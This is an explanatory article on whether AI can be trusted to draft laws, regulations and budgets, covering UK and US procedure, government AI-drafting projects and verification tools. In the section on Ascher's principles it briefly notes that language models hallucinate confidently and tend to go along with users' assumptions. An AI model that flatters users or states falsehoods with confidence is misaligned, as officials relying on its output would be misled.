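# Whether AI can be trusted to draft laws and budgets, and where research support becomes policy-making

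## How laws and budgets are made, and which steps AI can perform

A law begins as a decision that something should change and ends as text that courts and officials must apply. Turning the decision into text takes a lot of office work, such as reading the existing law, comparing remedies, estimating costs, and writing and rewriting clauses. Making a budget involves similar work, with forecasting in place of much of the legal reading. Legislators, ministries and government agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, and some governments plan to let it write most of the text.

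Whether AI can be trusted depends on the task. Finding every law that mentions the pension age is different from deciding what that age should be, and much of the dispute is about tasks that fall between the two.

### From a public problem to a law in force

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. Before it passes, its text is a bill.

In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, ministers sit in the legislature and usually command a majority there, so the government makes most of the choices before Parliament sees any text. A department with a proposal normally publishes a discussion document (a green paper), then a more detailed plan (a white paper), and consults the public. It also prepares an impact assessment, which estimates what the measure would do and cost. It must then win a place in the year's programme of bills. The government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025) puts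 the number of bids at around twice the number of places. A Cabinet committee must agree the policy before the department may send instructions to the drafters.

Those drafters are legislative counsel, the specialist lawyers who turn policy into the text of bills. In Britain they are called parliamentary counsel. The drafting instructions set out what the proposed law should do. A British government template, the *Checklist for Drafting Instructions* (2011), has departments explain what they want to happen, why it cannot happen under existing law, and how they think the law needs to change.

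*Legislative drafting* (2026), on the British government's website, uses an invented case to show how much work drafting can involve. Some studies suggest that fizzy pineapple drinks harm some consumers. The government thinks the evidence is too weak to justify restricting sales but wants to know how popular the drinks are. It asks the drafter to require sellers to report their sales to a regulator each year, exempt businesses that turn over less than £1 million, and set a maximum penalty of £2,000. The drafter writes a clause of seven subsections and returns it with 22 numbered paragraphs of comments and questions.

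Drafts go back and forth until the department and counsel are both satisfied. According to *Legislative process*, another British government guide, the bill then passes through the same stages in each House of Parliament. After a formal first reading, members debate its principles and vote at second reading, where government bills are rarely defeated. A committee then goes through the text line by line and considers amendments. The whole House can amend it again at report stage, and a third reading follows. Once both Houses agree on one text, the monarch's assent makes it an act, though many provisions take effect only after some months. Three to five years later, the responsible department should review how the act has worked and send its assessment to a committee of the House of Commons.

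The US Congress has no equivalent of a government that controls the legislative programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), written by Congress's own research staff, says the process varies greatly from bill to bill. Only members can introduce bills. They and their aides usually take an idea to their chamber's legislative counsel, where conversation largely takes the place of the written instructions used in Britain. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Career Opportunities* explains that the attorney has to understand both the problem and the intended solution, which can take extensive consultation. By law, the attorney must also stay impartial about the policy. The official text in govinfo's *Title 2—The Congress* makes it the purpose of the House office to help members achieve a "clear, faithful, and coherent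 expression of legislative policies", and forbids it to argue for or against a bill except in narrow circumstances.

Each committee of Congress receives far more bills than it can examine, and its chair chooses which ones to consider. The committee may hear witnesses on a bill. If it wants the bill to advance, it holds a markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and then on sending the bill to the full chamber. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), a nonpartisan agency with a staff of about 270, estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and gives informal estimates earlier, while members are still weighing alternatives.

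Most bills that reach the House floor go through a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds vote to pass. In the Senate, ending debate on a contested bill usually takes 60 of the 100 members. The two chambers must pass identical text, which the President can sign or veto; overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Once a bill becomes law, committees oversee how agencies carry it out.

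### How a regulation differs from a statute

Legislatures leave many details to others. A regulation is a binding rule that a government agency makes under powers a statute gives it. British ministers also make such rules, which are called secondary legislation.

In the United States, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, typically allows at least 30 days for public comment, reviews the comments, and publishes the final rule with its responses (Congressional Research Service, *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, 2026). A White House office reviews significant rules before publication. Most agencies must also analyze the costs and benefits of rules with large economic effects. A court can strike a rule down if the agency exceeded its powers or acted arbitrarily, and Congress can overturn a rule or deny the agency money to enforce it.

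A federal agency's regulation can bind people without Congress voting on its text. A federal appeals court said in 1987 that an agency making such a rule "stands in the place of Congress and makes law". The agency makes less of the policy itself when the statute is precise, because it has less room to set its own aims. When an AI system drafts a regulation under a vague statute, officials therefore still have a good deal to decide.

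### How a budget is made

Budgets separate forecasting from choosing more visibly than most laws do. In Washington, the Congressional Budget Office largely handles the forecasting. Its economists project income, interest rates and other conditions, then use these to estimate revenue from each major source. They also project spending for every federal account. These projections form the baseline, which shows revenue, spending and debt over ten years if current law stays broadly the same. In February 2026, the office projected a deficit of $1.9 trillion, or 5.8 per cent of gross domestic product, for the fiscal year ending that September, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

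Politicians handle the next step, allocation. The President sends Congress a budget, which *The Executive Budget Process* (Fiorentino and Riccard, 2022) describes as both a statement of policy priorities and a plan for dividing resources. Congress does not have to adopt it. The two chambers may agree on their own budget resolution, which sets overall targets for spending and revenue but does not provide money or change taxes. Congress provides money through legislation, because the Constitution lets funds leave the Treasury only under appropriations made by law (Saturno, 2023, *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*). Twelve regular appropriations bills provide the annual funding for most federal agencies. When some of them are late, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) calls common in recent practice, Congress passes temporary funding. In Britain, the annual Finance bill,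 whose main aim is to impose taxes, must start in the House of Commons.

### Language models, simulations and optimisers

The term "AI" covers both systems that learn statistical patterns from data and systems that reason from explicit rules, a distinction that matters for lawmaking (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025, *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*).

Developers train a large language model by having it repeatedly predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous collection of documents. After each round, a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions, to make the right continuation more probable. Further training, much of it on graded answers, gets the model to follow requests. When an official asks for a clause, the model generates its reply one fragment at a time, each depending on the request and the text so far.

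A language model can write like a statute because it has learned from many statutes. The same process can also produce a citation to a statute that does not exist. A false statement that the model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Developers reduce hallucinations by connecting models to search engines and legal databases. Current systems can also run code and carry out long, multi-step tasks. Verification, which means establishing that AI output is correct and complete before relying on it, is still a separate task.

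A policy simulation estimates what would probably happen if a government adopted a given law, tax or budget. To simulate a higher cigarette tax, analysts might start with data on who smokes and how much, estimate how many people would cut down as the price rose, then apply the new tax and add up the results. The Congressional Budget Office studied such an increase in 2012 and concluded that revenue would rise by about $41 billion over ten years and that spending would fall by less than $1 billion. The office's conventional estimates include changes in people's behaviour but hold the size of the economy fixed, while its dynamic analysis also includes changes in the size of the economy.

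An optimiser uses a simulation to search for the policy that scores highest on an objective, the measure used to rank policies. If *f*(*p*) is the simulated result of policy *p*, and *u* gives each result a score, the optimiser looks for the *p* that maximises *u*(*f*(*p*)). The simulation supplies *f*, but *u* has to come from elsewhere. When *u* covers a whole society, economists call it a social welfare function.

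An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of policy depends on *u*. Suppose a moderate cigarette tax would raise $40 billion and prevent 10,000 deaths, while a steep one would make more smokers quit, and so raise only $30 billion but prevent 20,000 deaths. If the objective counts only revenue, the moderate tax scores higher. If it also adds $2 million for each death prevented, the steep tax scores higher, at $70 billion to $60 billion. The steep tax ranks first whenever each death prevented counts for more than $1 million, and a better forecast of smoking would not settle whether it should.

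These tools can also work together. A language model can write the code for a simulation, run an optimiser over it and draft the resulting policy as a bill. A legislator who reads only the bill would not see the $2 million.

### Fact, legal technique and value

The Congressional Budget Office publishes estimates and lists of options but makes no recommendations because, it says, policy choices "inevitably involve value judgments" that it should not make. This rule separates research support from policy-making. Research support informs a decision but leaves it open, for example by finding existing law, listing options, predicting effects or checking text. Policy-making means choosing what a law or budget should achieve and who should gain or lose from it.

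Legal technique means drafting a text so that it does what its sponsors intend. It doesn't fit either description neatly, so it has its own label in the table.

| Step | Britain | US Congress | Mainly a question of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a goal | Ministers, Cabinet committees | Members, committee chairs, party leaders | Value |
| Comparing options | Department officials, after consultation | Members and committee staff, with research agencies | Fact, until someone ranks the options |
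| Predicting effects | The department, in an impact assessment | Congressional Budget Office; a joint committee's staff for taxes | Fact |
| Writing drafting instructions | Policy officials and department lawyers | Members and aides, often in conversation with counsel | Legal technique |
| Drafting | Parliamentary counsel | Legislative counsel | Legal technique |
| Scrutiny and amendment | Both Houses, in committee and in the chamber | Committees, then each chamber | Value |
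| The vote | Both Houses, then royal assent | Both chambers, then the President | Value |
| Later review | The department, then a Commons committee | Committees, through oversight | Fact |

For a budget, the revenue forecast and the spending baseline go under fact, and allocation and legislative approval under value.

A language model can write a plausible document for any row of the table, including a list of goals or a speech for the debate, but it cannot cast the vote. Its ability to write these documents is therefore little help in deciding which ones people should rely on it to write. The labels in the last column seem like a natural guide, with AI handling the facts, people deciding the values, and the technique open to debate.

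The labels are only a first attempt at sorting, and even the simple examples don't fit them neatly. The £1 million threshold in the pineapple instructions determines which businesses carry the burden. The cost estimates that Congress receives are labelled as fact, but by convention they do not typically include interest on the extra debt a bill would create, and Congress's budget committees could change that convention. Evidence from drafting offices and from experiments with AI will test the labels much harder.

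There are three main positions on how much of this work to give AI. Supporters of AI drafting would let it write most of the text of laws, provided that elected politicians set the aims and approve the result. A more cautious group would limit AI to research support, where it would find relevant law, predict effects and check drafts that people have written. Others would let only people write laws, however accurate AI becomes, because they consider the writing part of governing.

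## The case for letting AI draft laws

The first enacted law known to have been written by AI is a 2023 ordinance on replacing water meters in Porto Alegre, Brazil. According to *AI-Generated Law*, an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, the councillor Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT for help, and the council passed the bill unanimously without knowing that AI had written it. The same year, the California congressman Ted Lieu used ChatGPT to write a resolution supporting Congress's focus on AI. Lieu called it the first federal legislation written by AI, according to McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*.

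Neither man needed a change in the rules. Because a single legislator or aide can do this with a chatbot, Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, expect the practice to spread whether or not people approve. Much of their article is a forecast, and they doubt that the results will always be good for the public. They also explain at length why a legislature would want AI to write its bills.

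### Scarce staff, speed and consistency

Many legislators have almost no one to draft for them. Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House of Representatives, told McQue that legislators there have no offices and no paid staff. Priestley uses language models to summarise bills, suggest changes to draft wording and find out how other states protect the data they hold. The search on data protection led to a bill modelled on California's law.

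Legislators without staff have usually relied on outside help. Sanders and Schneier cite a study of state bills across the US, which found that the legislatures with the fewest resources borrowed the most text from other states or from lobbyists' model bills. Lobbyists do research and drafting for free, on behalf of clients with an interest in the law. Sanders and Schneier think a single AI tool could help an office about as much as several extra employees, at far lower cost. A legislator who could get a competent draft from AI would have less need for a lobbyist's draft.

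Speed matters most after a change of government, when a new majority wants to rewrite many laws at once. AI could help the majority keep its promises to voters sooner, though Sanders and Schneier concede that this might cause instability. Ohio has used an AI tool to revise its administrative law since 2020. Jon Husted, the state's lieutenant governor at the time, claims that the tool helped remove 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation.

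AI could also make bills more consistent. Suppose an insurance bill repeats a list of disasters many times but omits one disaster from one of the lists. A court might later treat the omission as deliberate. A tired human reader can easily miss it, whereas software can compare every list in the bill. In 2015, a mistake of just four words came close to bringing down the Affordable Care Act, the main US health insurance reform, and put services for more than 7 million people at risk. The Supreme Court excused the error. However, a legislature could also catch such mistakes by having people write the bill and using AI only to check it.

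### Detailed statutes and the balance of power

Sanders and Schneier's most distinctive argument is that AI could shift power from the executive to the legislature. A legislature can tell an agency to set reasonable efficiency standards for street lighting, which leaves most of the policy to officials. It can keep that policy with elected members by putting a standard for each type of lamp in the statute, but this requires knowledge of lamps and many more clauses. Language models can draft on street lighting as readily as on farm machinery, and can work through thousands of pages at a time. With their help, members could settle details that they now leave to the executive because they lack the staff.

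There is demand for such statutes, at least in Washington. One study that Sanders and Schneier cite measured how precisely laws enacted between 1993 and 2014 specified the agencies and officials who would share power over a policy. It found that significant laws passed under divided government were 65 per cent more complex than similar laws passed when one party held both Congress and the presidency. Legislators who distrust the president have good reason to leave the executive little discretion. Divided government has also become normal, occurring in 7 of the 34 Congresses up to about 1970 and in 20 of the next 28.

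In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the Chevron doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress now has to settle more questions itself or delegate them explicitly.

A commenter using the name Felix raised a good objection to *AI-Generated Law*. If AI correctly applies a legislator's principle to a thousand special cases, the statute could have stated the principle instead. If AI applies it badly, the statute will be full of mistakes. One could reply that somebody always has to apply a general principle, and that writing out the cases lets the legislature do so instead of an agency. But that assumes legislators have examined the cases. If none of them has, the agency loses discretion that the legislature doesn't gain, and the model's unexamined output becomes law.

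Vague laws can also be politically useful. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that Congress often prefers to let officials make the hard decisions and take the blame. AI can reduce the work of writing a precise statute, but that helps only when members want one.

### Frazier's outcome-oriented law

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposes that legislators state a bill's goals explicitly, turn them into measurable tests and run the bill through simulations before voting (*AI & The Law*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast). The test might be the number of cars entering the city for a congestion charge, or carbon emissions for a climate bill.

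The simulation should also show how people might exploit the law. Frazier's example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. Frazier thinks the act has given opponents of new housing too many chances to block construction, and has a hunch that a simulation might have revealed some of those weak points in advance.

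Stated goals would remain useful after a law passed. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier argues that the main test of a law should be whether it fulfils its purpose. He recommends clauses that make a law expire unless the legislature renews it, with the criteria for renewal set out at the start. One of his examples is a rule that long-haul truckers must place warning triangles near a stopped truck to make it visible. A driverless truck has nobody on board to put out triangles, but warning lights on its sides could serve the same purpose. Reviewers would notice this sooner if they started from the rule's aim than if they checked compliance with its text.

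In Frazier's proposal, legislators set the objective, simulations estimate how well a bill would meet it, and a language model can revise the text until the estimates improve. Even with perfect simulations, legislators may struggle to set one objective, since a majority may agree on a text precisely because its members want different things from it. One member may back a congestion charge to reduce traffic and another to raise money for buses, but a charge high enough to empty the roads would raise little money. If they had to agree on a goal, the bill could lose its majority. Frazier sees the pressure to choose as an advantage, since deciding what a law should achieve is the legislator's job.

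### What governments have announced and produced

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. On 14 April 2025 its government announced that it would use AI to write new laws and revise old ones, under a new Cabinet unit called the Regulatory Intelligence Office. Officials projected that this could speed up the legislative cycle by as much as 70 per cent, according to *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*, from Middle East AI News, reported that the system would link every federal and local law to court rulings and public services, track each law's effects daily and propose amendments.

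A white paper followed in January 2026. Its central idea is a "digital twin", a live digital copy of the country's legal system on which officials could simulate the effects of a change. The state news agency WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes AI as assisting legislators, with people making the decision at every critical point. The original announcement had emphasized speed, but one of the paper's principles puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law", according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*. The office's director wrote the paper with staff from the consultancy PwC and the AI company Presight, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper* (2026). Both firms worked with the government on the project, so the paper is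 better read as a plan than as an independent assessment.

By late 2026 the system was still under development. *مريم الحمادي* (2026), a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan on a speech that November, quotes the Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, as still aiming for up to 70 per cent. The government hopes to make the system available in 2027 to public bodies, legislators and legal specialists, who would review its drafts. The report mentions no law that the system has helped write. The country's hereditary rulers set the overall goals, but the system is also meant to find gaps in the law and suggest drafts to fill them. It would therefore go beyond writing up politicians' decisions and influence which problems get a law.

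Faster drafting alone is also unlikely to meet the 70 per cent target. *AI-Generated Law* points out that drafting rarely holds up a new law; people take much longer to bargain over its content. If a law takes ten months and drafting takes two of them, even instant drafting would save only 20 per cent of the time. To reach 70 per cent, the Emirates would have to shorten research, evaluation and negotiation as well. AI may help with the first two.

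The US Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. The news organisation ProPublica, which obtained records and interviewed six employees, reported that Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told staff that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. Zerzan wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Writing would therefore take up a tiny part of even this accelerated schedule, and public comment comes afterwards.

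At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. The presenter typed in keywords on a topic suggested by the audience, and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of a proposed rule but, one employee recalled, seemed to lack the text of the rule. A stronger model would probably have included the text, but it would still have had to guess the rule's purpose, because keywords contain far less detail than the drafting instructions that a British department prepares. At a later meeting Zerzan said the department wanted "good enough" and did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one.

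ProPublica reported that the department had produced one draft rule, for the Federal Aviation Administration, which was still unpublished when the story appeared in early 2026. The department's leaders set the goal of faster rulemaking, and Zerzan said that President Trump was "very excited" about the initiative. The department was short of staff, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since Trump's return to office. Those losses also left fewer experts to catch errors in the drafts.

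In July 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a company founded that year, to scan existing regulations and guidance for text that could be simplified. The order was part of an effort to cut regulation by a third. Vulcan's product can also propose new wording, with citations, but the announced task was closer to research than to drafting. The governor's goal shaped that research, because a search for things to cut will not find rules that ought to be stricter.

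McQue does not say how many rules Virginia has changed with Vulcan's help. Youngkin left office in January 2026. Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, called the article inaccurate in a comment under it and denied working for two other organisations that the article named as users. His comment did not mention Virginia.

In November 2026, Kazakhstan's parliament, the Qurultay, presented a bill on children's digital safety that it had prepared with its own AI platform, AI-Quryltai. The platform analysed risks, citizens' appeals and foreign practice, then helped draft the text using a legal model that draws on more than 800,000 legal acts. The resulting draft contains more than 120 amendments to existing law, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform*. Deputies reviewed and revised all of the AI's proposals with outside lawyers and security experts.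 The bill now goes to the government for review while a parliamentary working group continues to refine it, according to Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill*. The platform is still in pilot testing.

Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, the deputy who heads the parliament's AI laboratory, insists that AI does not determine the substance of policy. Yet Dinara Zakiyeva, the deputy speaker and a co-author of the bill, says the platform helped develop the measures themselves. One is a filter that would keep children from any app or game that has not been labelled and verified. Deputies wanted to protect children, but it is also a policy question how much children and developers should give up for that protection, and by Zakiyeva's account the AI helped to answer it.

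Of the five projects, only Alberta's has produced a law in force, the Alberta Whisky Act. Dale Nally, a minister in the Canadian province, announced a plan in late 2025 to use AI to develop it (Castanet's *Alberta minister reportedly putting together first AI-generated legislation in Canada*). By the time the government introduced the bill on 31 March 2026, Nally was describing a smaller role for the AI, which he said had analysed data and supplied the "building blocks" (Global News' *Alberta government tables legislation to designate official Alberta whisky label* (2026)). Bowyer (2026), in *Why Alberta’s AI-drafted Whisky Act is a stroke of genius*, says the AI compared whisky rules from around the world and helped produce a first draft, which legislative drafters, the justice ministry and the Cabinet then reviewed. Bowyer, who works for a member of the provincial legislature, also claims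 time savings of up to 80 per cent but gives no source.

The act took effect on 21 May 2026, according to Fasken's *Distilled Law, Part 1*. Whisky sold under the Alberta label must be made and bottled in the province, with local water and at least two-thirds local grain. People set the goal of the act. Distillers had told the government that they struggled to stand out from other Canadian producers, and the premier, Danielle Smith, decided to address this with a legal definition. Who chose the two-thirds minimum is less clear, since Nally described the final text as the combined product of "human eyes" and the AI program.

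Nally considered whisky a suitable test because no lives were at stake, according to an account on Mondaq. It was a sensible place to begin, but a test on an industry-backed label is little evidence of how AI would handle a bill on policing or pensions. Randy Goebel, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who favours AI drafting, told Castanet that the mock legislation in his research had needed changes. He attributed 40 per cent of the errors to the ambiguity of ordinary language.

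### Lobbyists can use the same tools

AI may make legislators less dependent on lobbyists, but it also makes lobbyists more productive. The political scientist Amy McKay studied 564 amendments that a Senate committee considered for the Affordable Care Act in 2009, along with the positions and campaign contributions of 866 lobbying groups. Some lobbyists' comments went directly into amendments. McKay calls such small insertions "microlegislation". Contributions to particular senators on the committee raised the amendments' chances of passing. She also showed that computer models could predict which amendments were likely to succeed, and *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023) identifies that ability as a critical part of an AI lobbyist.

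Nay (2023) had a language model read bills in Congress and judge whether each was relevant to particular companies. When it found a relevant bill, it wrote to the sponsor asking for changes. The model did better than assuming every bill was irrelevant. That is a weak baseline, but today's models are far more capable. A lobbyist could now have one search thousands of bills for openings and draft a small amendment for each.

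Supporters can answer that legislators, opposition parties and journalists can also use AI to look for hidden favours. That should help, provided they see an amendment in time to examine it. The lobbyist still has an advantage, because one successful insertion may make up for a hundred failed attempts, while the people checking have to catch every one. Priestley also passed on to McQue the worry that a committee might accept a lobbyist's AI-written wording without sending it to legislative counsel, so that no lawyer reads it. Priestley knew of no case where this had happened.

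The objection also applies to the argument for detailed statutes. A law with a thousand special cases has far more places to hide a favour than one with ten. It may reduce officials' discretion but increase the influence of whoever wrote the special cases. Disclosing who supplied each amendment and leaving time to read it before the vote would limit the damage, though both would slow the process.

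### More law is not always better law

AI makes both good and bad bills easier to draft. Frazier, one of the more enthusiastic advocates of AI in lawmaking, shares the worry that legislatures will write too much. *Avoiding policy malpractice in the age of AI* (Frazier, 2025) criticises the belief that "any law is better than no law" and the urge to do something whenever a gap appears.

Limited debate time offers some protection in a legislature. Bills in London and Washington already compete for too little of that time, so faster drafting would mainly lengthen the queue or the bills themselves. Agencies face less of a check because they can issue regulations without a vote. Zerzan told Transportation Department staff, "We're flooding the zone."

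Supporters point out that AI can also shrink the body of law, as in Ohio and Virginia. But deleting 2.2 million words doesn't show that the law has improved, any more than adding them would, since some of the deleted words may have protected somebody. Frazier's test of whether a law achieves its purpose is a better measure, because it would count against a useless new rule and in favour of an old one that works.

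Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Dubai, expects the Emirati system to change the rules for businesses more often. Each time, businesses would have to find out what had changed and adjust to it, even if the change was good. A target for faster legislation doesn't account for that work.

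## The case for limiting AI to research and checking

A legislature with overworked staff and inconsistent bills can use AI to look for the inconsistencies and do some of the staff's reading, and leave the writing to people. Wade Ballou, who led the US House's drafting office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI can help lawmakers process information but cannot replace the art of drafting, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. The European Parliament took a similar position in a November 2026 resolution, passed by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions. Members saw a role for AI in gathering evidence and in simplifying and evaluating laws, but said it should not replace human political responsibility, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

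Under this middle position, AI may find, compare, summarise and test, while people decide what a law should do and finalise its text. People must still decide which research to hand over, since AI can make mistakes in a summary as well as in a draft clause.

### Ascher's verification principle

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Jordan Ascher, policy counsel at Governing for Impact, proposes an answer for US agencies that write regulations. Ascher starts from the strengths and weaknesses of language models. They can explain almost anything that people have written about at length, but they hallucinate, and they sound just as confident when they are wrong. They also tend to go along with the user, and over a long conversation may start to treat the user's assumptions as established. Ascher compares such a system to a diligent junior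 employee whose work a manager has to review.

The central principle is that an agency should not use AI output when verifying it would take at least as much effort as doing the work. Suppose an agency lawyer asks a model whether a proposed rule is consistent with one court decision. The lawyer can check the answer by reading the decision and comparing it with the rule. If the question is whether the rule is consistent with all relevant precedent, the lawyer can read every case the model cites and still not know whether it missed one. To find out, the lawyer would have to search the case law, which is the work the model was given.

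If, for example, a full search takes 40 hours, AI can save up to 38 of them when checking its answer takes two, but none when checking means repeating the search. The agency could save all 40 hours by skipping the check, but it would be relying on an answer nobody had verified.

If the model flags a particular decision as conflicting with the rule, the lawyer can check this quickly by reading the decision, but a finding that nothing conflicts is hard to check. The principle therefore leaves room for AI to search all the case law, provided the agency treats any conflicts the AI flags as leads and doesn't treat an empty result as confirmation that there are none.

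Ascher also wants agencies to use no more AI text than their human reviewers can check. If a draft rule takes one reviewer two days, an agency with ten reviewers can handle 25 drafts in a working week, however many the model can write. Ascher would have senior staff do an extra review of drafts that directly shape a regulation. Ascher therefore regards plans to automate most of the work on a rule, such as the Transportation Department's, "with extreme skepticism".

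Ascher does not settle whether an agency can rely on AI to summarize public comments. The agency must answer the significant ones, and a court may strike down a rule if the agency doesn't. To check that an AI summary has missed nothing important, staff might have to read all the comments themselves. Ascher suggests testing the system on past rulemakings instead, by comparing its summaries with the agency's own analysis.

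That suggestion loosens the principle more than it may appear. People rely on calculators because of their record, without redoing each sum. If a model matched experienced staff on enough past rulemakings, an agency would have some reason to trust it on a new one, and a similar test could justify relying on it to search all precedent. A record is weaker evidence when the new rule is unlike the old ones, and a high average offers little assurance when one missed comment could invalidate a rule. Ascher calls the whole analysis provisional because the technology is changing quickly.

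### Software that reports its own failures

US bills often change existing law through instructions such as striking "or" at the end of a subparagraph. Someone who sees only the bill can't tell how the amended law would read. Since 1929 a House rule has required committees to show how each bill they approve would change current law. For large bills, committee experts used to spend weeks applying thousands of amendments to hundreds of statutes, according to *Executing United States Bills into Law* (Mador-Haim and Hershowitz, 2023). In October 2022 the House released the Comparative Print Suite to do this work. Mador-Haim and Hershowitz built its language-processing part.

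The software first looks for phrases such as "is amended". It then translates each amendment into two small formal languages, one for the place in the law and one for the change. The place might be subparagraph (C) of section 983(f)(8) of title 18, and the change might be to strike "or" at the end. The software retrieves the current text from a database, makes the change and shows the result. The U.S. House Clerk's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* lists the suite as AI, but the software applies an explicit grammar and does not predict words as a chatbot does.

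If the software can't complete a step, it returns an error. For example, if a bill strikes "President" from a passage where the word appears several times, but doesn't say "each place it appears", the drafter's intention is unclear and the software gives a warning or an error. Slides from the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) list other messages, including one for a provision that the software can't find.

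The software parsed 94.5 per cent of about 194,000 amendments in bills from the 117th Congress (2021–22) and fully carried out 69 per cent. Many failures came from gaps in the database of laws. Others came from typing errors or conflicts in the bills, so a failure can reveal a drafting mistake.

A success rate of 69 per cent would be poor if the system hid its failures, but staff know which amendments they still have to work through. Hershowitz told Politico that the suite has no hallucinations, and it has little chance to produce any because it only rearranges words from the bill or the law. It could still misread an instruction, and the 69 per cent counts completed amendments without comparing them with results made by hand. But a reader can quickly check any instruction against its result, so the suite fits Ascher's principle well.

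*Comparative Print Suite* (2026), by the Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, reports that all House staff can now use software to compare versions of a bill. More than 400 of them, along with the whole drafting office, can also use it to see how a bill would change the law. Producing the official code of laws involves editorial judgement, and the officials responsible still do that themselves, without the software.

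### Sorting amendments in the Italian Senate

Opposition members of the Italian Senate sometimes try to slow a bill down by filing huge numbers of amendments that differ by only a few words. Staff then have to find the similar ones so that senators can vote on them together. *Clustering Similar Amendments at the Italian Senate* (Agnoloni, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) describes software that helps staff do this.

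The software leaves out very common words and counts how often each remaining word or number appears in an amendment. The counts form a vector. For two amendments with vectors *a* and *b*, the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The score is 0 if two amendments share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Every amendment starts in its own group. The software repeatedly merges the closest groups until the next merger would put two amendments that score below 0.8 in the same group.

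Committee staff had already grouped 1,247 amendments to one bill and 659 to another by hand. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the staff and 0 means no better than chance, the software scored 0.95 on the smaller set and 0.71 on the larger one. Many of its mistakes involved amendments like "in paragraph 1, letter s, delete number 2" and the matching instruction for number 3. Without the word "in", these two share six of their seven words and numbers, so their similarity is 6/7, or about 0.86. That is high enough to put them in one group even though they delete different provisions.

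The researchers then had the software replace each reference to a part of the bill with a single code, and the score on the larger set rose to 0.87. Some mistakes remained. If the software separates two similar amendments, the Senate may waste a little time, but if it merges two different ones and nobody notices, a senator could lose a separate vote on a proposal. Staff can catch a wrong merger by reading the grouped amendments. *How AI helps Italian Senate manage amendments*, from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, says people review, approve or change all the results.

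Officials at Westminster also had more success with a search tool than with an editing tool. Members of the House of Commons have recently submitted more than 500 written questions on some days, compared with a historical average of about 300. The search tool made duplicates much easier to spot, according to Davies (2026), in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament*, though estimates of the time saved vary. The tool to edit questions automatically made less progress, and staff eventually applied fewer editing rules instead of using it.

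### Estonia's accidental tax exemption

In December 2025 Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, accidentally exempted online casinos from tax for 2026. It had meant to lower the tax on remote gambling gradually from 6 to 4 per cent. Tanel Tein, a leading legislator on the bill, says a September comment from the finance ministry added the words "skill games", which meant the tax no longer covered games of chance. A correction in November removed the words, but they reappeared in the version for second reading, according to ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*. The mistake cost about €2 million a month.

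A person found the error first, although *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) credits an AI tool with flagging it. *Estonia inadvertently abolishes online casino tax* (SBC News, 2026) reports that Aivar Kokk, a member of the parliamentary committee, told the public broadcaster about it. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, then saw the news and wondered whether AI would have caught the mistake. He asked Claude and Gemini whether the law and the amendment contained inconsistencies. Both models found the problem immediately, according to *From Slip-Up to Solution*.

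Ilves spent three or four hours building a tool called Apsakaleidja, or "Mistake Finder", which runs every draft bill before the parliament through a language model. It looks for broken references, arithmetic errors, impossible dates, inconsistent terminology, and contradictions between a bill and its explanatory memorandum, according to ERR News' *Estonian prime minister recommends parliament use AI to check bills*.

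The episode is limited as a test of AI checking because Ilves already knew that the text contained a mistake. It is encouraging that the models found the mistake without being told what it was, but a trial on one faulty law can't show how often they would raise false alarms on sound ones. Ilves admits that some of the tool's "high risk" warnings are pedantic. The tool also reads only the draft bills, so it may miss conflicts with existing law.

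False alarms do much less harm than the error, however, because an official can check a suspect clause and dismiss the warning in a few minutes. Officials told Ilves that they had already used the tool to correct mistakes in other bills.

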